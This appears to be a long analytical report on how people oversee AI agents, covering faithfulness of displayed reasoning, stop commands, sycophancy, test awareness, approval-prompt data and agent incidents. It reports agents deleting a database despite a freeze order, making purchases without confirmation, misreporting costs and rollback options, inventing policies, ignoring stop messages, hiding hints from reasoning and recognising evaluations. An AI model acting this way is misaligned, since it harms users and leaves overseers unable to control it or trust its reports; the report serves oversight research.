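Displayed reasoning is faithful if it includes the considerations that determined the answer. Researchers can't test this by asking the model, so they change part of the prompt and check whether the change appears in the reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option. If the hint changed the answer, it should have appeared in the reasoning.

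When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. The unfaithful explanations, which left out the hint, were on average longer than the faithful ones. The party planner might choose a restaurant because an advertisement called it the best in town, then give a detailed comparison of prices and distances without mentioning the advertisement. These models are now well over a year old, and a hint in a test question is easier to leave out of an explanation than a long calculation.

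OpenAI's newer tests measure how much a model can control what appears in its reasoning. Researchers give the model a question and an instruction about its reasoning, such as to alternate capital and small letters or to think about something else. Among reasoning traces of roughly similar length, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%.

In one example, Astra was asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse". It answered correctly, but its displayed reasoning described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug. A model can therefore reach a correct answer while displaying reasoning that could not have produced it. The example doesn't establish that Astra hides its reasoning in ordinary use, because Astra had been instructed to write that description.

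OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside ordinary text, so tasks that require many written steps still leave evidence. But according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra's reasoning is less likely than its predecessor's to contain incriminating information. This mainly affects the staff and software that monitor the model, because ordinary users generally see only a summary of the reasoning.

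### Stopping when told to

Some tests examine whether models resist being shut down, but users more often need an agent to drop one task or action partway through. OpenAI tested dots by changing conditions mid-task, for example by withdrawing permission. They responded correctly in 45 of 49 cases, including all 17 in which a permission explicitly changed. Seventeen cases is a small sample, since an agent that failed 16% of the time would still pass all of them about once in twenty attempts.

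To stop, a voice assistant must first go quiet and listen. *Full-Duplex-Bench* (Lin and colleagues, 2025), an academic benchmark, plays recorded interruptions while a voice system is speaking. It measures whether the system replies to the interruption, how relevant the reply is, as scored by another model, and how soon after the interruption the reply begins.

| System | Replied to the interruption | Relevance of reply (0 to 5) | Average delay |
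|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi | 100% | 0.8 | 0.26 seconds |
| Gemini Live | 89% | 3.4 | 1.18 seconds |
| Freeze-Omni | 87% | 3.6 | 1.41 seconds |

Moshi, an experimental system from the French laboratory Kyutai, answered almost immediately, but its answers were usually irrelevant. A benchmark that reported only speed would have ranked it first. The researchers also tested for the opposite error, starting to talk when the user has only paused. In one set of recordings, Moshi did this 98.5% of the time and Google's Gemini Live 25.5%. An assistant that responds to every sound will do well on interruptions and badly on pauses, so a useful benchmark has to report both. A later version of the benchmark also measures how long the assistant takes to stop speaking.

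The systems in the table date from early 2025. Since July 2026, ChatGPT's default voice models have been full-duplex, meaning they listen while they speak (OpenAI, *GPT-Live System Card*, 2026). OpenAI advertises the larger of these models to developers as better at handling interruptions. However, its figure of almost 80% fewer interruptions comes from a language tutor and seems to count how often the assistant cut in on the learner, not how quickly it stopped when the learner spoke. The figure is also OpenAI's claim about its own product.

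None of these voice measures covers the underlying task, so a quick, relevant apology gets full marks even if the deposit has already been sent.

### Warmth, accuracy and user agency

*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) examines how warmth affects a model's answers. The three Oxford researchers trained five models, including GPT-4o and two sizes of Meta's Llama, on replies rewritten to sound warmer while keeping the same content. They then compared the warmer models with the originals on questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

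The warm versions gave wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often on average. The gap grew to about 12 points when the user said they were sad, and to 11 when the user stated a false belief with the question. Someone who writes "I'm so worried about money, but the deposit is refundable, isn't it?" combines both conditions, and could lose money if the assistant wrongly agrees.

The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge, so an ordinary benchmark could have missed the loss of accuracy elsewhere. When the researchers trained some of the models to sound cold instead, accuracy held up, which suggests that warmth itself was responsible and not just the additional training. This gives developers a reason to retest accuracy after changing an assistant's personality. The result may not apply to every friendly assistant, because the researchers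 used one fairly simple training method and a developer could reward accuracy and warmth together.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model had become excessively flattering and agreeable. The company later explained that the update had done well in automated tests and that users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases specifically measured flattery.

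*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of behaviour. It tests whether a model asks clarifying questions, corrects misinformation, leaves important decisions to the user, encourages learning, avoids manipulating the user's values and keeps social boundaries. A model would lose marks for guessing the number of guests instead of asking, or for choosing the user's career for them.

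Support for user agency was low to moderate and varied widely between developers. Anthropic's models had the highest average support but the lowest score for avoiding value manipulation, so an average can hide a weakness that matters to a particular user. More capable models did not consistently do better. The researchers are independent of the large developers, but they used language models to write the simulated requests and grade the replies. A high score means that a language model judged the replies supportive, and only a study of people could show whether users made better decisions.

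### From the test to the product

The same model can behave quite differently under different settings. OpenAI's confirmation policy, the default for its users, more than halved GPT-5.6 Sol's unwanted outcomes, but companies that build products on OpenAI's models can replace it. OpenAI advertised custom confirmation policies when it introduced GPT-5.4, as a way to suit different levels of risk tolerance. A travel company could therefore use a model with an excellent published score and tell it to ask for confirmation less often.

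An assistant's permissions matter as much as its instructions. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 deleted some users' files when they had given it full access and it was running without a sandbox, which limits what a program can change. Nothing contained the mistake, although the model was no less careful than it had been in testing. Conversely, OpenAI ran many of its tests without the filters and monitors that protect its products, so some dangerous actions in those tests might have failed in ordinary use.

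Models also increasingly recognise tests. In OpenAI's simulation of employees' work, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be under evaluation in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 1% in the original conversations. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where this appeared in either model's reasoning, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. That is some reassurance, but the models may have recognised other tests without mentioning it in their reasoning.

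Apollo found much higher rates in its own tests, 41% at one reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. Given these rates and the short testing period, it concluded that the low level of misbehaviour it saw was not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. If an agent behaves well because it suspects a test, its score won't predict how it behaves with a real bank account.

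## What users say and what usage records show

In the experiments on supervising agents, people mostly worked for a single session on tasks someone else had chosen. To learn how people supervise assistants in their own work, researchers have to interview them, survey them, or study usage records.

### How developers say they supervise agents

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Twelve used coding agents every day, and thirteen had at least seven years of programming experience. The three researchers worked at Microsoft, and so did twelve of the developers, because developers at other firms were often reluctant to discuss confidential work. The researchers identified four forms of oversight from the interviews.

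| Form of oversight | What developers did | What made it hard |
|---|---|---|
| Control set beforehand | Wrote standing instructions; listed things the agent must never delete | They knew little about how the agent worked and felt they had little control over it |
| Joint planning | Drafted a plan with the agent; split the work into small pieces | They couldn't tell how much detail the agent needed |
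| Live monitoring | Glanced at the agent's log or reasoning | An agent that had gone wrong was hard to put right midway |
| Later review | Read the changes; ran tests | Code they hadn't written took longer to understand, and every correction meant another review |

The developers rarely watched their agents work. Most never set out to read an agent's reasoning, and those who looked usually skimmed it. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as a task taking unusually long. The researchers suggest there was little to watch, because the developers had already split their work into small tasks that agents finished quickly.

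One developer said that redirecting an agent partway through didn't get it back on track, so it was better to stop it, rewrite the request and start again. Starting again works for code nobody has used yet, but not for a deposit the party planner has already paid.

Reviewing everything carefully would have taken too long, so developers relied on four shortcuts. They checked the agent's plan instead of its work, assuming it had followed the plan. They treated passed tests as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed summaries and file changes for anything odd. When they didn't know a subject, they tended to trust the agent.

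The second shortcut is the easiest to test against other evidence. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, every silent defect had passed the automatic checks, so a developer who treated a pass as proof would have accepted all of them. Several interviewees recognised that the shortcut is only as reliable as the tests. It is even less reliable when the agent writes the tests as well as the code, because the same misunderstanding can affect both, and the tests may then pass faulty code.

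The fourth shortcut is hard to avoid. One developer released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that it looked legitimate. Another gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Agreement is useful evidence if the agents tend to make different mistakes, but two agents built on the same model may well make the same ones.

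Like the users interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me*, developers were more careful when the stakes were high. One who worked on part of a larger system read and approved every line, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on prototypes. Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to having more material than anyone can read, which seems fair. But we can't tell from the interviews which shortcuts let errors through, because nobody inspected the developers' code. The developers may also have described better habits than they have.

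### What people say about trust and control

Surveys reach far more people, but they usually ask about AI in general rather than a particular assistant. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, a global study by Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) from the University of Melbourne and the accountancy firm KPMG, is one of the widest-ranging. According to KPMG (2025), only 46% of people were willing to trust AI systems. Yet in the findings about work, 66% said they relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% said they had made mistakes because of AI.

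These answers fit Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance. People can doubt AI in general and still send off a paragraph it wrote because they are in a hurry. But the 66% is not a rate of overreliance, because the survey could not measure how many unchecked outputs were wrong. The 56% covers only mistakes that people noticed, so someone who never checks their outputs could truthfully report none.

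Americans show a similar split between attitude and use. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February for the Pew Research Center report *Americans and AI 2026*. About half (49%) used chatbots, up from a third in 2024, when the question was slightly different. About six in ten were not confident that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and 71% expected AI to make their personal information less secure. Adults under 30 were the most likely to expect AI to harm society, although younger adults are the heaviest users of ChatGPT. A person can reasonably distrust the industry and still think its product is good at finding restaurants, so this distrust isn't evidence of how carefully someone checks a booking made by an assistant.

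Questions about control have a similar problem. Most Americans think they have little or no control over whether AI plays a part in their lives, according to Pew Research Center's *AI in Americans' lives*. Their answers could refer to a bank that uses AI to assess loans as easily as to an assistant they chose to install, and a better stop button would help only with the assistant.

Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a July 2026 survey of 5,154 US adults. Using AI appeared to raise people's confidence considerably faster than their knowledge. However, the participants came from an online panel rather than a random sample, and people who are already confident may use AI more. If the pattern is real, people won't learn from experience alone when to doubt an assistant.

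Surveys about shopping are closer to the example of the party planner's deposit, but their results disagree. Practical Ecommerce reports a February 2026 Ipsos survey of 1,500 US adults, in which 27% of the youngest adults but only 4% of people aged roughly 46 to 80 would let an agent choose and buy a product without their approval. Six months later, ConsumerAffairs (2026) reported a survey of more than 2,000 US consumers, in which 69% would let AI buy something without their approval of the individual transaction.

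Opinion probably did not change that much in six months. The second question apparently let people think of any purchase, and people trusted assistants most with routine ones. Many people would probably let an assistant reorder printer paper but not choose a venue. A setting that lets users choose which purchases an assistant may make, and up to what price, would capture this better than a single "buy without asking" switch.

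### What experienced users do differently

Usage records show what people did, rather than what they remember or intend. The most detailed published records on user control come from Claude Code. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% by 750 sessions.

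Experienced users also interrupted more. New users, with around ten sessions, interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.)

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this reading, experienced users supervise at least as well as before and focus their attention where it is needed.

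The same figures also fit a less reassuring explanation, that people are supervising less. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users leave more than 90% of steps alone. Users also have to be watching an agent to interrupt it, and the developers in the interviews said they rarely were.

Anthropic had its model Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. Anthropic doesn't report whether this mix is the same for new and experienced users. If it is, the rise from 5 to 9 interruptions per hundred turns includes only about 1.3 extra interruptions to supply context or a correction, while experienced users have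 given up many of the prompts at which they could have refused an action.

The figures also don't follow the same group of people as they gain experience. They cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared the following February, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions was averaging about five a day. These people may have worked differently from the start. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input, and that Claude Code's default settings at the time steered new users towards approving each action.

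The rise in interruptions is evidence against the simplest worry, that people stop paying attention altogether once they are used to an agent. Choosing between the two interpretations would require knowing which turns contained a mistake and whether experienced users interrupted those turns more often than others.

A later study offers some support for the more favourable reading. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry them out. People who seemed to know more about the task delegated more. A typical request from a novice set off about five actions, and one from an expert about twelve. Novice sessions ended in "verified success" 15% of the time, compared with 28%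 to 33% for sessions at the intermediate level or above.

The measures of expertise and success both have weaknesses. A model rated each user's expertise from the transcript, partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so some of the link between expertise and success may come from how the study defined expertise. "Verified success" required firm evidence such as passed tests or saved work, which is much the same shortcut that the developers described. A session that met this standard but left an unnoticed defect would count as a success.

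Users also gain some control when the agent asks them questions. In the February study, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. It most commonly stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%); requests for approval made up 11%. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. The count also omits questions Claude should have asked but didn't, such as how many guests are coming.

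Outside Claude Code, the company sees less. It examined 998,481 individual actions by agents that other businesses had built on its models. A person seemed to be involved in 73% of them, and 0.8% (about 8,000) appeared irreversible. People were less often involved in complex tasks (67% of actions) than in the simplest ones (87%). Claude made these judgements too, and in manual checks it sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so the true rates of human involvement are probably lower.

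### What a 97% approval rate can show

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts and rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. It also reported that 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks.

Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but says that such a high approval rate suggests many users click without reading. They may well do so. The approval rate can't establish it, however, because it doesn't reveal how many of the actions were unwanted. Consider three users who each answer 1,000 prompts:

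| | Unwanted actions | Unwanted actions approved | Wanted actions refused | Approval rate | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every prompt and judges correctly | 30 | 0 | 0 | 97% | 0% |
| Refuses 3% of prompts at random | 30 | 29 | 29 | 97% | 97% |
| Refuses only the most obvious problems | 100 | 70 | 0 | 97% | 70% |

The first user is a perfect supervisor, and the second might as well not be there. In general, if w is the share of actions that are unwanted, O is overreliance and U is underreliance, then:

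approval rate = (1 − w)(1 − U) + wO

Anthropic's records give the approval rate, 97%, but not w, the share of actions that were unwanted. If we knew w, we could calculate a minimum for overreliance, the share of unwanted actions that users approve. Users who refuse 3% of prompts can stop at most 3% of actions, so when w is above 3%, overreliance is at least 1 − 0.03/w. If 10% of actions were unwanted, users would have approved at least 70% of those. If only 1% were unwanted, users could have refused every one and still approved 97% of prompts. The experiment with 1,053 testers is much better evidence of inattention, because the researchers knew that the command they had planted was dangerous.

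The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that users aren't approving everything by reflex. It also fits the interviews, in which developers planned carefully so that they would have less to review later. But a plan gives people more to disagree with than a command does. Someone may reject a sound plan because they have thought of a better one, while few people care how an agent lists the files in a folder. The difference between 39% and 3% therefore reflects both how closely people read and how often they had a reason to object.

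The approval rate also leaves out prompts that users have switched off. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and most of them had one broad enough to allow almost any command. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. 62% of users had skipped permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for commands.

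These figures are better evidence about the old prompts than the 97% is, because turning off a prompt is a deliberate choice. But these users weren't necessarily all reckless, since some sessions that skip the checks may run in a sandbox, where a mistake can do little damage. The 25% is also a share of sessions, so a minority of heavy users could account for much of it.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

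Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, to find out whether automated approval prevents harm in real work. It used only accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe any harm was and, separately, from 0 to 10 on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 represented damage such as deleting rows from a live database.

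Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action at severity level 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode, which uses an automated approver. Anthropic found a higher rate with manual approval at every severity level it tested.

These percentages are not rates of harm per session, because they leave out every session that the safety systems didn't flag. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each kind:

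| | Sessions flagged | Seriously harmful, among those flagged | Seriously harmful sessions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual approval | 1,000 | 6.3% | 63 |
| Auto mode | 3,000 | 2.4% | 72 |

With these invented numbers, auto mode has the lower percentage but a larger number of harmful sessions. This reversal happens whenever auto-mode sessions are flagged more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. Anthropic doesn't publish how often each kind was flagged. The rates could differ if the safety systems flag dangerous attempts as well as completed actions. The approver blocks many such attempts, so auto mode would have extra flagged sessions in which nothing bad happened, which would lower its percentage. The bias could also run the other way, in which case auto mode would be even safer than it looks.

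Users also chose which mode to work in. Those who turned on auto mode in May and June were early adopters, who may have been more skilled or had better backups, and people working on live databases may have preferred to approve each action themselves. Users who let Anthropic analyse their data may differ from those who don't. The grading is also somewhat uncertain, because the grading model had to judge from a transcript whether a user had asked for something.

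The result still deserves some weight because it comes from real work and matches the controlled experiment on which method stops more dangerous actions. But it doesn't show how much harm auto mode prevents. To measure that, Anthropic could randomly assign willing users to one mode or the other and count serious harm in all their sessions, flagged or not.

### How the default changed

When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, Claude Code by default required users' approval for every file change and terminal command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Users on the Team plan could try auto mode as a preview. By 10 July, all Claude Code users could turn it on.

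On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. According to Anthropic's product notes, people who had already chosen a default kept it unless they accepted a one-time offer to switch, and defaults set by an organisation did not change. Auto mode remained optional at first for Enterprise customers and companies using Claude through cloud services, though Anthropic planned to make it the default for them too.

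In an update dated 22 October, Anthropic said it would extend the change beyond Claude Code, making auto mode the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the same three plans from the following week. It said it would email Enterprise administrators before changing their accounts' default.

The August change had a reasonable basis. If people catch few dangerous commands and many have turned off the prompts anyway, a second model that blocks most dangerous commands is likely to protect them better than the prompts do. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't keep them safe, but noted that auto mode still lets some dangerous commands through.

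Willison worries more about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. Anthropic reported that an outside company, Trajectory Labs, had made 720 such attacks on Anthropic's latest models in auto mode and that none had succeeded. Willison wanted more independent confirmation. He doubted that any version of auto mode could stop an attack in which a software package's ordinary-looking setup instructions tell the agent to run a second, malicious package. He prefers to keep the agent away from data and tools that could do harm.

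Less evidence supports the October change, because Anthropic says its published data apply specifically to Claude Code. Programmers can often restore an old version of a file, and they can run tests. Someone who uses a Claude app to write to guests or book a venue has fewer ways to recover from a mistake. Auto mode is designed to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment, but a booking for the wrong number of people might pass as an ordinary booking. The user would no longer see a prompt where they could notice the error.

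Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, reports that people on its business plans who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more proposed code changes, though busier teams may have adopted it sooner. Users can still switch back to manual approval, but most people leave defaults alone, so the default largely determines how many of them ever see an approval prompt.

The new default will also make future usage records harder to interpret. When the software asked about everything by default, users who turned off the prompts had decided to trust the agent, or were at least tired of being asked. Now a new user may never see a prompt simply because they kept the default setting.

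### Which controls products document

Usage records from one company can't show what controls other products offer. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the public documents of 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. These included chat assistants, agents that operate a web browser, and platforms on which businesses build their own agents.

| What the documents show | Agents (of 30) |
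|---|---|
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| No stop option, although the agent works autonomously | 4 |
| A detailed record of the agent's actions, with its reasoning | 10 |
| Only a summary of its reasoning | 6 |
| No usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reaches a usage limit | 12 |
| No default practice of disclosing that the agent is an AI | 21 |

(The rows overlap, and some agents fall outside a given pair of categories.)

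The four agents without a documented stop option were Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. The last three are business platforms, where an agent can start on its own when an email arrives or a record changes. Being able to stop an agent matters a great deal there because there may be nobody watching when it starts work. Some other business platforms had a stop control, but it could only halt every agent at once or take an agent out of service, so an employee who wanted to cancel one wrong refund might hesitate to use it.

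Staufer and colleagues found that users of two browser agents, Perplexity's Comet and Browser Use, had no easy way to step in between sending a request and the agent finishing. Five of the 30 agents offered a "watch mode", which lets users follow critical actions as they happen. For someone using an agent to book a party, this difference could matter more than the choice of model, since nearly all the agents used models from the same three families.

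The index is a study of documents, so it measures what companies tell the public. An agent might have a stop button that its documentation never mentions, or a documented one that fails to cancel work already handed to other systems. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four sent substantive comments. The findings also predate August 2026, when the EU's rule on telling people they are dealing with an AI took effect, so some of the 21 agents may have changed since.

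Missing documentation is a problem for users even when an assistant has a stop button. They can't compare undocumented stop buttons when choosing an assistant, and they have little time to search for one when they discover a payment going wrong. An audit in which testers pressed every stop button during a task and recorded what continued afterwards would be more useful, but much more work.

### Companion apps and the goodbye

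In the survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 4% of US adults said they used chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support. These users can close the app at any time, but the chatbot may make leaving harder by giving them reasons to stay.

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues examined how popular companion apps responded to 1,200 goodbyes. Roughly four in ten responses put emotional pressure on the user, for example by making them feel guilty for leaving, hinting at something they would miss, or describing the character holding them back. In experiments, replies like these made people send more messages after saying goodbye. Curiosity and anger seemed to explain this better than enjoyment. People who recognised the pressure thought worse of the app.

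The audit can't establish that developers planned the replies. Human dialogue contains plenty of reluctant goodbyes, so a model trained on it may produce them without any instruction to keep users talking. But a developer who measures success by conversation length has little reason to remove them. In that company's usage records, an extra ten minutes would look the same whether the user was irritated or contented.

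China's draft rules included a right to leave, which directly addressed chatbots that pressure users to stay. California's break reminders for minors do less, because a chatbot could show the reminder and then plead with the user to ignore it. A simple test for such apps would be to say goodbye and see whether the chatbot accepts it in its next message.

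## Incidents in which users could not see, stop or undo

Usage records seldom show what happened when something went wrong, but in an incident report, a customer or reporter may describe what appeared on the screen, what they tried, and what the agent did next.

### Sorting 695 incidents

Wang, Zhu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University classified incident reports by what broke down between the agent and the people around it, in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026). They started with 3,754 records from two public collections, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, and selected those that concerned a known agent product, carried an "agentic" tag, or had "agent" or "bot" in the title. After removing duplicates, they checked the remaining 950 against the linked news reports and dropped 255, about half of them because the system wasn't an agent. The final 695 include chatbots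 and voice assistants because the researchers use "agent" broadly.

The researchers checked 280 of the records the search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, the two collections would hold about 230 more, so the 695 are perhaps three-quarters of the total. All 23 fitted the existing categories, which suggests that the missing records affect the counts more than the categories.

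Wang and colleagues classed 453 incidents as low autonomy, meaning that the user took part at each step, and 242 as high autonomy, meaning that the agent led while the user delegated, approved or watched. To categorize the failures, two of them described what went wrong in 200 incidents, grouped the descriptions, and revised the groups over more than sixteen rounds. This produced 12 "failure modes", arranged under stages adapted from Amershi and colleagues. An incident can count under several modes.

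The two researchers then coded 139 incidents separately and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 for the failure modes and was 0.95 for autonomy. These scores are high, but the researchers had spent sixteen rounds writing the definitions together, and an outsider might apply them differently.

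Eight of the modes bear directly on what a user can see, stop or undo:

| Failure mode | What people could not do | All | Low autonomy (of 453) | High autonomy (of 242) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear role | Tell that it was an AI, or in what capacity it was acting | 88 | 63 | 25 |
| Limited visibility | See what it was doing, had done or would do | 38 | 19 | 19 |
| Insufficient control | Easily pause, redirect or limit it | 81 | 45 | 36 |
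| Boundary violation | Keep it within what they had asked for | 261 | 170 | 91 |
| Undetected failure | Notice an error before it had further effects | 152 | 114 | 38 |
| No timely intervention | Act in time on a problem they could see | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| Failed intervention or handoff | Regain control by stopping it or reaching a person | 42 | 25 | 17 |
| No effective repair | Undo or correct the result | 42 | 22 | 20 |

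(The other four are untraceable sources, behaviour that drifts over time, permissions that outlast their purpose, and unhealthy dependence.)

Boundary violations make up about 38% of the incidents at both levels of autonomy. The levels differ most in how often users lacked time to step in, which happened in about 1% of low-autonomy incidents and 22% of high-autonomy ones. These are shares of published failures, not of all uses, and Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from them about how common each failure is. The 42 failed interventions might come from a thousand attempts to stop an agent or from ten million, because successful attempts don't get published.

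### The policy that "Sam" invented

In April 2025, programmers noticed that Cursor, an AI coding tool, was logging them out whenever they switched computers. One of them emailed customer support and got a reply from "Sam," an AI. According to eWeek, the reply said that Cursor was "designed to work with one device per subscription as a core security feature." Cursor had no such policy, and the logouts came from a bug.

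CCStartup's *Company apologizes after AI support agent invents policy that causes user uproar* (2025) describes a customer who did not suspect that Sam, the support agent, was an AI. Sam's reply cited a policy that did not exist. Other users who read about the reply on Reddit took it as official confirmation of a new rule, and some reportedly cancelled their subscriptions.

The customer could have questioned the reply or asked for a second opinion, but had no reason to. The reply came through Cursor's own support channel, was signed with a human name, and sounded definite. Cursor's staff would have known the policy was false, but it seems none of them read the reply before it went out.

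This incident supports the EU's rule that people must be told when they are dealing with an AI. A customer who knew that software had written the reply might have asked a person to confirm it. However, the notice would not have revealed that the policy was invented. Invented policies can also be more expensive than a limit on devices. Fortune noted that Air Canada's chatbot told customers about a refund policy that did not exist.

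### A dozen eggs for $31

Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler spent a week testing OpenAI's Operator in early 2025. According to his account, which the NZ Herald reprinted, he gave it his address and asked it to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. He also logged in to several grocery services so that it could search them, without thinking about the credit cards he had saved there.

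Operator found eggs for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order. Fowler told it that it could add more eggs to check the final price, but it moved to another site, Instacart. He then walked away from his computer. A few minutes later, his credit card app alerted him to a purchase. The eggs cost $13.19, and delivery, service, a tip, priority handling and a bag brought the total to $31.43, but Operator reported $19.68.

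OpenAI had designed Operator to ask before any purchase, and *Introducing Operator* told users that they could take over the browser. Operator did not ask Fowler before buying. OpenAI told him that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. In OpenAI's own tests, Operator had asked for confirmation of about 92% of risky actions, so an occasional purchase without confirmation was to be expected. Fowler's remark about adding eggs may have contributed, because it allowed Operator to start filling a shopping cart, which did not require confirmation.

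The second control didn't help Fowler because he was in another room. He had asked for a search, which doesn't seem to need watching, and was relying on a confirmation request to alert him. The same week, he caught a different error by checking the browser window. Operator had told him about an internet plan for $13 a month, but the window showed "-US$13", the difference from his current bill.

The card company's alert was the only warning that worked, and it came after the payment. Without access to Fowler's saved card, Operator could have compared prices but not bought anything.

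### A freeze that nothing enforced

Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, had been building an app with Replit's coding agent for nine days in July 2025 when he told it to freeze the code and change nothing. He returned to find it had erased his database of business contacts, according to an English press report reposted in Universidad de Alicante's *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* ("When AI deletes your database"). Fortune (2025) reports that the lost data covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

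Lemkin had clearly ordered a freeze before the deletion. The freeze failed because it was only an instruction to the model, and nothing outside the model blocked deletions. He learned of the deletion too late to stop it.

Replit's agent told Lemkin that he could not roll back the database to an earlier saved state because it had destroyed every version. But Lemkin wrote in a post reproduced in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue*, "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." A description of the rollback feature quoted by The Stack mentions database changes, but says that a rollback affects the "development environment", so a user might well have wondered whether it covered live data. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he could have lost data that could still be recovered. He later told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim.

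Many reports repeated the agent's explanation that it had "panicked", but the agent generated that text after the event, so it is poor evidence of why the agent acted. The agent also generated the claim that it had destroyed "months of work".

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones and was working on a planning-only mode for the agent. Both are stronger safeguards than telling the agent in chat not to make changes, provided the agent has no credentials for the live database.

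### Stop commands the software did not recognise

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through messaging apps. Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, had been using it on a test inbox for weeks. In February 2026 she asked it what it would archive or delete in her real inbox, and told it "don't action until I tell you to".

The real inbox was much bigger. A model can take in only so much text at once, so when a session grows too long, the software compresses the earlier part, a process called compaction. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue as saying she believes her instruction disappeared during compaction. This is her own diagnosis, and she allowed that she might have missed another instruction telling the agent to be proactive.

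Unlike Fowler and Lemkin, she could see what was happening. Her screenshots, which Landymore describes in *Meta’s Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake That May Cause*, show the agent announcing a "nuclear option" of deleting everything before 15 February that was not on its list of emails to keep. She typed "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything", then "STOP OPENCLAW". The deletions continued, so she ran to the computer running OpenClaw and shut down its processes.

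OpenClaw did have a stop command. According to PC Gamer, someone replied to Yue that the single word "stop" would have ended the task. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* supports this, as it shows that the developers' tests had previously covered single words such as "stop", "abort" and "wait". Release notes dated 24 February list "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" as new stop phrases (OpenClaw, 2026). Yue had typed both, along with a third phrase. The new version also accepts exclamation marks.

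A message still has to match a stop phrase exactly, because an agent that stopped at every "stop" would abandon its task when the user mentioned the nearest bus stop. But people in a hurry are unlikely to type an exact phrase, especially one they have never been told. A stop button would have spared Yue from guessing the phrase, but she was instructing the agent through WhatsApp, which has no button for stopping an agent.

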